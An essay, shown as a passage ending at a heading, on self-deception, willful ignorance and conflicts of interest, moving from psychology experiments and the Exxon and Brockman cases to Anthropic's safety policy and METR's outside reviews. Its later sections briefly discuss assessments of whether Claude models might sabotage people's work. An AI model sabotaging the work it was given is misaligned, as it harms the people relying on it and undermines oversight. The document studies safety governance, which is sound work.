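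SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew it was leading others to infringe a patent. The Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. According to FindLaw's summary, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Willful blindness is worse than recklessness, where a person merely knows of a serious risk, or negligence, where they should have known of it. The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha met both requirements. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge.

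Kennedy was right about the psychology, because someone who strongly suspects that a patent exists could still be wrong. But if only knowledge counted, companies could protect themselves by telling their lawyers nothing.

The test also misses some people who deceive themselves. An executive who suspects a danger and refuses to open the report is willfully blind, but one who has already talked themselves into thinking the danger is remote doesn't meet the first requirement, however bad their reasons. They may still be negligent. Self-deception can therefore help people defend themselves in court as well as persuade others.

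### Six dollars or five

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), Dana, Weber and Kuang tested whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. Each participant chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 left the stranger with $5. According to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), 74 percent took the $5.

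In another version, the stranger's two payments had an even chance of being swapped, in which case taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Of the people who clicked and learned that taking $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25 percent took it.

Clicking and then choosing fairly would have cost a participant 50 cents on average, compared with taking $6 without looking, and would have raised the stranger's average payment from $3 to $5. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that people weren't just trying to impress the experimenter.

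*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. When people could avoid the information, 40 percent did, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone had it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two of the researchers suggest that people want an excuse. Those who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who got the information automatically. The researchers argue that there should have been no difference if people failed to look only because they were lazy or confused.

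But lazy people might be less generous, which would produce the same difference without anyone wanting an excuse. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested other explanations by having 878 people make several decisions about donations to charity. When participants' own money was at stake, 22.5 percent ignored the hidden information. When they were dividing money between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4 percent still ignored it. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5 percent didn't look, and these people tended to score lower on measures of generosity.

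Of the people who ignored the information when their own money was at stake, a third ignored it every time, which looks like inattention. About 41 percent of them ignored it only when their own money was at stake. Roughly half of that 41 percent had also been generous when they couldn't avoid knowing, so about 21 percent of the ignorers fully fit the excuse explanation. The true share could be higher, because some people who were always selfish may have avoided the information to feel less guilty.

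People's willingness to look also depends a lot on the setting. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies. Participants stayed ignorant more often under time pressure, and much less often when they had to choose explicitly whether to look. An employee who hasn't opened an alarming report may therefore be looking for an excuse, or may just have a lot else to read.

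Few of the people who didn't click would meet the Supreme Court's test, which requires a high probability and a deliberate action. They knew there was a 50 percent chance that they were hurting the stranger, and they merely left a button alone. Because they knew the odds, they also didn't need to believe anything false to stay ignorant. The experiments are good evidence that people avoid information, but they provide little evidence of how anyone comes to believe that a dangerous thing is safe.

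### Clifford's shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, describes how a sincere belief might come to serve the believer's interests. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it wasn't very well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, decides to trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. He watches it leave with a light heart, and when it sinks, he collects the insurance.

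Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that the ship was safe. Clifford thought this was no defence, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford argued that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The earlier voyages were some evidence that the ship was sound, but not much. A ship with a 5 percent chance of sinking on each voyage survives 20 voyages with probability

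0.95²⁰ = 0.36,

and this one was getting older. The shipowner would surely have thought of that if he had been buying the ship.

Philosophers disagree about whether people like the shipowner deceive themselves on purpose. On one view, defended by Donald Davidson, self-deception is rather like deceiving someone else. The shipowner believes that the ship is unsafe, and this leads him to try to make himself believe the opposite. It is hard to see how he could hold both beliefs, or carry out a plan that would fail as soon as he noticed it. People can sometimes deceive themselves on purpose by relying on a bad memory. A forgetful person who wants to miss a meeting could write the wrong date in their diary, and sincerely believe it a month later.

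Alfred Mele, in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), argued that self-deception doesn't require an intention to deceive oneself, or two contradictory beliefs. On his account, people deceive themselves if:

- they come to believe something false
- their wishes biased how they treated the evidence
- this bias caused the belief
- the evidence they had favoured the opposite conclusion.

The shipowner only has to want the ship to be sound, dwell on her safe voyages and stop thinking about the repairs.

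Mele's account fits the experiments on motivated reasoning better, since participants reached convenient conclusions through ordinary steps such as selective memory. Critics reply that self-deceivers can be very good at avoiding exactly the evidence that would upset them. A shipowner who never finds time to see the surveyor seems to know what the surveyor would say. But a suspicion is enough to keep him away, so he can be willfully blind at first and self-deceived later.

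The dispute affects what an investigator could find. If Davidson is right, the shipowner once believed the ship was unsafe and might have written that down, whereas if Mele is right, he may never have believed it.

### Tracing the blame

Clifford blamed the shipowner for his belief, but it may be easier to blame him for not having the ship inspected. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith considered a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith called an earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". If the doctor deserves blame for not reading the journal, his ignorance is culpable. Smith thought it was harder to say whether he also deserves blame for the treatment. He believes he is helping, and another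 doctor might have skipped the same issue and never treated a premature baby.

In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen doubted that we can often trace blame in this way. The doctor may have skipped the journal because he mistakenly thought he had a good reason to. On Rosen's view, he deserves blame for that mistake only if it came from an earlier failure for which he also deserves blame. The chain ends only at a moment when he knowingly did what he believed he shouldn't do, all things considered. Rosen thought such moments are very hard to identify, because people who give in to temptation may have briefly changed their minds and thought it was all right. He concluded that we should rarely be confident that someone deserves blame.

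If the shipowner thought "I ought to have her overhauled, but I won't pay for it", the chain ends there and he is clearly to blame. But if the cost had already persuaded him that an overhaul was unnecessary, Rosen would have to look further back for something he knew was wrong when he did it. Motivated reasoning makes this a serious problem, because someone whose wishes bias every step of their reasoning may never knowingly do anything wrong.

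Another philosopher, William FitzPatrick, replied in 2008 that people can deserve blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, if it was reasonable to expect better of them. This seems right about the shipowner, who had obvious warning signs and whose passengers could not check for themselves. Spiekermann defends a more modest principle, that people have an obligation to find out facts if they can do so easily and if knowing them would help a well-meaning person act better. Applying this principle to a company doesn't require deciding whether any of its staff ever had a guilty thought.

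### Speaking without caring

In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that later became a bestselling book, Harry Frankfurt described speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. The shipowner did care whether his ship was safe. A liar hiding that it was unsafe would care too, because liars have to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits their purpose, which may turn out to be true, and hides the fact that they don't mind either way. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because people who practise it can lose the habit of paying attention to how things are.

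He also thought people can hardly avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know little about. Chief executives often have to do this. An AI executive who knows a lot about computing may have to answer questions about employment, war and the meaning of life in a single interview.

It can be hard to tell bullshit from sincere belief until somebody produces contrary evidence. A sincere believer will usually want to argue with the evidence or change their mind, while a bullshitter will probably just say something else. But bullshit can turn into belief. Competitive debaters, for example, began to believe a randomly assigned side after 15 minutes of preparing to argue for it. Similarly, an employee who first recites the company's mission because the job requires it may believe it a year later.

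### Exxon's forecasts

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined all 16 known forecasts of global warming that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, which appeared in 12 documents. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts matched what later happened, depending on the measure. On average, they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in academic and government forecasts. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right.

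Exxon gave the public a very different impression. An internal memo from 1988 said the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, "because the models simply are not that good". Exxon's own scientists had made a forecast in 1982 that implied a difference of 1.3°C.

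Supran and colleagues conclude that the company misled the public. Two of them have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperatures. In one of the lawsuits, officials in Boulder, Colorado, accuse Exxon and another company, Suncor, of misleading the public about their products' role in climate change. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court to Hear Bid by Oil Companies* (2026). Whitehurst (2026) reported that the Supreme Court agreed in February to hear the companies' attempt to block the case.

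The executives' state of mind is harder to determine. The scientists plainly believed their forecasts, and published some of them in journals. Whoever wrote the 1988 memo was planning what to stress for the company's benefit, which is consistent with lying or bullshit. Raymond might have believed his scientists and lied, persuaded himself that climate models were unreliable, or never looked closely at the forecasts. Exxon circulated the 1982 forecast widely among its managers, so ignorance isn't a very good excuse, but the forecast can't show what Raymond thought 18 years later.

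A record of how he planned for warming in private would be better evidence of whether he was sincere. If he approved spending to protect Exxon's own facilities from warming while publicly doubting that it was happening, that would look like lying. If he rejected such spending because he thought the risk was imaginary, he was probably sincere, but he would still be culpably ignorant because his employees could easily have explained the evidence to him.

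### Greg Brockman's diary

Elon Musk's lawyers obtained private evidence of this kind for his lawsuit against OpenAI. It is a diary that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether their nonprofit needed a for-profit company to raise money.

According to Fortune (2026), in September 2017 Brockman wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". On 6 November he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a B-corp (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

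Musk argued that these entries revealed a fraud, in which the others secretly wanted a for-profit company while leading him to believe that he was funding a nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says instead that Musk had demanded that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, and that they never agreed because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then change course. It also says that Musk knew they preferred a for-profit company and had supported one himself. It quotes notes of a September call in which Musk discussed moving to a B-corp and said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

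Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the diary could support several interpretations, including Musk's claim of fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Brockman testified at the trial that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Tabios reports that the jury didn't have to decide who was right about the diary because it found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

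The diary answers some of the four questions. Brockman doesn't seem to have been deceiving himself about what he wanted, since he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also recognized before making a promise that it would be a lie, which supports OpenAI's account. But he wrote that if they later fought over a conversion, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company, which fits that account less well. Whether anyone lied depends on what the founders told Musk, which the diary alone can't establish.

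The line about a billion dollars shows that Brockman had his own gain in mind while he was thinking about OpenAI's structure, but not that the money made him believe OpenAI needed a for-profit company. That belief was convenient for him, but it may well have been true. The founders had good evidence that donations wouldn't be enough, and according to Brockman's notes, Musk thought donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

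### A postponed test

A diary entry records someone's state of mind on one day, and that state of mind can change. Suppose the head of testing at an AI company suspects in February that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and puts the chance at 60 percent. The company has a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. The head of testing postpones the test until after the launch.

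Had they run it, there was a 56 percent chance of a flag, which would have raised their estimate to 86 percent. Otherwise, the estimate would have fallen to 27 percent. Averaging the two possibilities gives

0.56 × 86 + 0.44 × 27 ≈ 60 percent,

which is where they started. Not looking gives them no reason to be less worried.

Postponing the test may not be willful blindness if the test would take a month and the company is adding the strongest safeguards whatever the result. But if the head of testing would have found the time had they expected a reassuring answer, they are avoiding the result.

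In April a customer asks about the danger. The head of testing says the company has no evidence that the model can help make weapons. This is literally true, but only because nobody has run the test, and they know the customer will misunderstand. In June they tell a conference that the model is the safest on the market. This is bullshit, because they don't know how it compares with its rivals and haven't thought about it.

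By the following February, they put the chance of danger at only 10 percent. Part of the fall is reasonable, because nobody has reported a misuse. If a dangerous model had a 50 percent chance of causing a known incident within a year, the quiet year should lower the estimate to

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43 percent.

No new evidence explains the rest of the fall, but a year of reassuring other people might. If it does, and the model is in fact dangerous, the head of testing has probably deceived themselves. They would now say the same thing in private. A new colleague who reads their reports and agrees would be making an honest error.

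Somebody finally runs the test, it flags the model, and further checks confirm the danger. The head of testing tells the board that nobody had any reason to suspect a problem. This is a lie if they remember the first February, but a sincere mistake if they have forgotten it. In that case, the board may never learn that there was reason for suspicion unless somebody kept a note.

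## What organizations do against interest-driven belief, and how well it works

Organizations try to prevent convenient beliefs in many ways, each of which works on only some of the causes. One way is to keep a record of suspicions. If the head of testing had written down the suspicion in February and given the note to somebody else, the board could have read it a year later. Teaching people to reason better does little for a chief executive who never hears the bad news, and a confidential hotline is no use when everyone sincerely agrees that there is nothing to report.

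### Questions, critics and training

Readers of the capital punishment studies dropped their double standard when they asked themselves how they would judge the same study with the opposite result. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) also tested this on people who were checking an impression of someone's personality. Thinking about the opposite possibility made their checking less one-sided, and it worked better than telling them to be fair. The students who negotiated over the motorcycle accident did something similar when they wrote down the weaknesses in their own case, and their disagreement about the judge's award shrank by more than three quarters. This result is more encouraging for companies because the students had money at stake.

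Asking people for too many objections can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to think of ways an event could have turned out differently. Thinking of two made the real outcome seem less inevitable, but trying to think of ten made it seem more inevitable, apparently because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A launch form with ten blank lines for objections might therefore do more harm than a form with two.

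In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, and its supporters often say that it makes people 30 percent better at identifying what could go wrong. That figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who studied how people explained an event they took as certain but didn't check whether their reasons were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had 178 people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and the researchers didn't test whether premortems led to better plans.

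Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with having a group member who really disagreed. The real dissenter led the others to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did. Nemeth and colleagues also found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for their original view. However, a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied only on an expert's advice. An appointed critic is therefore better than none, but a company that has lost its real dissenters can't fully replace them by having people take turns as devil's advocate.

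Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* that having to justify a judgement improves it only under rather narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience has to be well informed and to care about accuracy and about how people reached their answer. People also mustn't know what the audience thinks, because otherwise many of them move towards its view. Staff who report to a chief executive with well-known opinions don't meet that last condition.

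In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and their lead grew over time, but those who answered for their methods were better at passing on useful knowledge. These results complicate the earlier advice of many researchers that organizations should judge people on how they decide, since fear of a bad result makes people defensive. However, the forecasters' questions were answered within months. Nobody will ever score the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, so a company can only judge how its staff arrive at that belief.

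Training has done better than many psychologists expected. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people watch a video or play a computer game about common biases, including confirmation bias. The game reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and 24 percent two to three months later. The video reduced it by about 19 percent both times. The tests resembled the training, so they were easier than real life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave graduate students a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them it was related to the training. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the risky option that fitted their first impression.

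Nobody in these training studies stood to gain from the wrong answer. People with a stake may understand confirmation bias but see it mainly in others, as the negotiators did when researchers warned them about bias.

### Hiding the stake, selling it or admitting it

People can't lean towards the answer they want if they don't know which answer that is. In many medical trials, the people who assess patients don't know who received the drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, found 21 trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36 percent. If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, unblinded ones would typically have put the cut at about 49 percent:

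1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.49.

Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments, more than 1,000 in all, and found no average difference. The earlier comparison is less affected by differences between trials because blinded and unblinded assessors worked on the same trial. But researchers who use both probably do so when the outcome is a matter of opinion, which is where bias is most likely.

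An AI company could blind some of its safety tests by mixing a new model's answers with older models' answers and having graders score them without knowing which model each came from. The executives who decide on the launch would still know what is at stake, but they would at least start from scores that nobody had skewed in the new model's favor.

When blinding isn't possible, people can judge first and learn their stake afterwards. This order made commission-earning advisers more honest in Gneezy and colleagues' experiments. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with more than 9,000 people in which advisers could say which order they preferred. About 30 percent wanted to judge first, which would make it harder to fool themselves. More than 40 percent wanted to see their commission first, even if that cost them something. Judging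 first curbed self-serving advice only among people who had wanted to judge first. If that result holds at work, making the order optional will mostly help the people who need it least, and making it compulsory may do little for the rest.

Employees who sell their shares, as critics urged Anthropic's staff to do, no longer have a personal stake in the share price, but they still work for the company. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents paid a flat fee were still biased towards their clients, so selling shares probably leaves much of the bias in place. It is more useful for people who have no other tie to the company, such as outside reviewers.

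Disclosure is the most popular remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had looked at it closely. Advisers paid for their partner's accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more when their partner guessed high suggested about $20 when the conflict was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. People who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses ended up about a dollar higher than those of people who didn't know.

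The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate, a kind of moral licence. Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often turned it down so that they had nothing to disclose. An AI researcher who has already accepted the shares is in the same position as the advisers in Cain and colleagues' study, who could not avoid the conflict.

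### Reviewers, loan officers and whistleblowers

A person who didn't start a project has less reason to defend it. New executives at the Californian banks, for example, wrote off their predecessors' bad loans. A bank can also make it routine to hand loans to someone new. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that monitored a borrower more closely, or gave the account to a different officer, when the borrower's risk rating got worse. These measures had some of the intended effect. But the loan officers set the ratings themselves, and they became reluctant to lower them because a lower rating would bring extra monitoring.

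Whistleblowers can bypass a reluctant officer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than either auditors or the financial regulator did. Of the employees who were named, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. In health care, American law often lets them claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards help.

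Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets a quarterly summary, and Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep former staff from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's old exit terms could. Anthropic says that since early 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might breach the policy.

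These protections are worth having, but they are for people who think the company has broken a rule. An executive who follows every procedure and sincerely but wrongly concludes that a model is safe hasn't broken one. An employee who disagrees would have to treat the disagreement as a breach or argue it out with colleagues who mostly see things the executive's way.

### Heart trials before and after registration

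An advance commitment is a rule, fixed before the evidence arrives, about what will follow from it. Medical researchers make one when they register a trial and name its main outcome before they have any results. Otherwise they can measure ten things and report the best. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on each of ten unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is

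1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22 percent.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Trial registration became a requirement around 2000.

| When researchers published the trial | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
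|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

In about half of the later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in many of those trials and believed it.

This was a comparison over time, so registration may not explain all of the drop. Patients' ordinary care had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help, and earlier researchers may already have found the drugs that worked best. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few other explanations, such as changes in how often companies helped pay for the trials. The drop is so steep that registration probably explains much of it, but nobody can say how much.

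Registration also works only if somebody checks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the trial researchers had said they would measure. Fifty-eight had discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about, such as missing outcomes or new ones not declared as new.

Once the researchers have named the outcome, though, a standard calculation shows whether the trial succeeded, for example whether fewer patients died. That takes very little judgement, whereas deciding whether an AI model has reached a dangerous level of ability takes a great deal.

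### Two objections to the same rule

Anthropic's first safety policies were advance commitments of this kind. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause and relies much more on the company making a strong argument that its models are safe.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, to an outsider, the main point of the old levels was to bind Anthropic. When the time came, the company would have to do the expensive thing or admit that it hadn't. A company that only needs an argument it finds convincing can always produce one if it cares enough about the result, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz adds that even people who trust Anthropic to decide this might not want OpenAI, Google or Meta to do the same. This fits Kunda's plausibility constraint, because a vague standard makes more arguments look reasonable.

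On the other side, Holden Karnofsky says the old rule put staff under enormous pressure to find that models weren't dangerous. Williams and Freund accept that the rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold. They think the rule's escape clause would have been no better, since it would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the risk from competitors. The loan officers are good evidence for this side, because they had a clear rule with an unpleasant consequence and protected themselves by not seeing the borrower's problems.

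*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) experimentally tested ways to stop people putting money into a failing product. Among the most effective were setting a minimum target in advance, with an agreement to change course if the product missed it, and making a bad result less threatening to the person deciding.

The two objections are about different steps. A dangerous model gets stopped only if somebody declares it dangerous and the company then acts:

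P(stop) = P(declare) × P(stop, once declared).

A fixed rule raises the second probability, and the downsides of triggering it lower the first. The figures in the table are invented and assume that the model is dangerous.

| Rule | Who judges | Danger declared | Company stops once danger is declared | Model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The company | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Flexible | The company | 70% | 20% | 14% |
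| Fixed | An independent body | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Flexible | An independent body | 90% | 20% | 18% |

If the company judges itself, the fixed rule stops more dangerous models, as Mowshowitz would expect. But the public hears the truth less than half as often as it does under the flexible rule, which is Karnofsky's complaint. The fixed rule is no longer better if pressure is so great that the company would declare fewer than about 16 percent of dangerous models dangerous. An independent judge removes most of the conflict between the two sides, because it loses nothing by calling a model dangerous. Under the flexible rule, though, an independent judge adds very little, because the company can ignore its verdict.

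A company's own judgement can be good enough when the consequence is bearable. In 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against weapons misuse without proof that it needed them. Those protections were hard to build but achievable, and Karnofsky thinks the policy pushed the company to build better ones than it otherwise would have. The next set of safeguards would have required something close to a pause. Karnofsky concluded that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is probably right about motivating staff, but a rule that requires only achievable things won't stop a company when it ought to stop.

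Mowshowitz also relays the critics' argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, voluntary self-government has failed, although the company deserves some credit for noticing. A government could decide instead, but Mowshowitz concedes that officials with a veto over every release could use it as leverage for other ends. The judge therefore has to be independent of whoever is in power as well as of the company.

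### Who decides under Anthropic's current policy

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, has been the officer since at least November. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards, and their approval is required only if it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Mowshowitz would instead require their approval for any substantial increase in capability and give some of the technical staff a veto.

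The Trust has to approve any outside reviewers. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone who works there. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

But whether the policy requires a full outside review depends on Anthropic's own judgement. The review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model is "highly capable" and has removed so much from the public report that outsiders can't judge it. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

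The same conclusion can still force Anthropic to delay development. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause partly because the prospect of a forced pause distorts judgement, but it kept this narrower commitment and still decides for itself when it applies. The Trust can also ask for an outside review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and says it should at least do so next time.

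### What outside reviewers have found

METR has nevertheless reviewed several of Anthropic's reports by agreement. The first was in October 2025, when Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the full draft and the public one, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the newer Opus 4.6, described the evidence as generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

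METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 had given the same reassuring answer, a survey that small couldn't rule out that one in six of their colleagues would disagree. METR (2026) also objected to how the survey framed its questions and to the narrow choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research in key fields.

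This is roughly what one hopes to get from an outside reviewer. The miscounted answer made the model look less capable, which suited Anthropic, and nobody who checked the report before publication had caught it. But it was also a small mistake that anyone could make. A reviewer who kept finding small mistakes over several years, nearly all of them convenient for Anthropic, would have good evidence of bias.

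The August report was a harder test because Anthropic's models were by then close to an important threshold. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. One of its indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

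The public sentence was true to Anthropic's best estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 has no practical significance, and only one of them would have been on the safe side of the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but also considered it plausible that the models in use in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date the report covers, so it could correct the record but couldn't affect what Anthropic did in the meantime.

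METR had also spent August to October investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The company gave it scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They also thought that by October 2026 AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

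In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its main policy. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the investigation and was giving a personal opinion. That same week, Anthropic said in the document it filed for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This gap could be explained by the reluctance Karnofsky described to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are burdensome, or by an honest disagreement over such an uncertain figure. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, and reasonable changes in method moved it from 1.1 to 2.9.

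An organization's interests are also hard to identify here. A company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed, while the same news would alarm its safety staff.

Readers can't settle the matter from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but it would also be convenient if the evidence were embarrassing. METR could say where Anthropic had removed something important, which helps, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggested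 that Congress demand the full version.

### How independent the reviewers are

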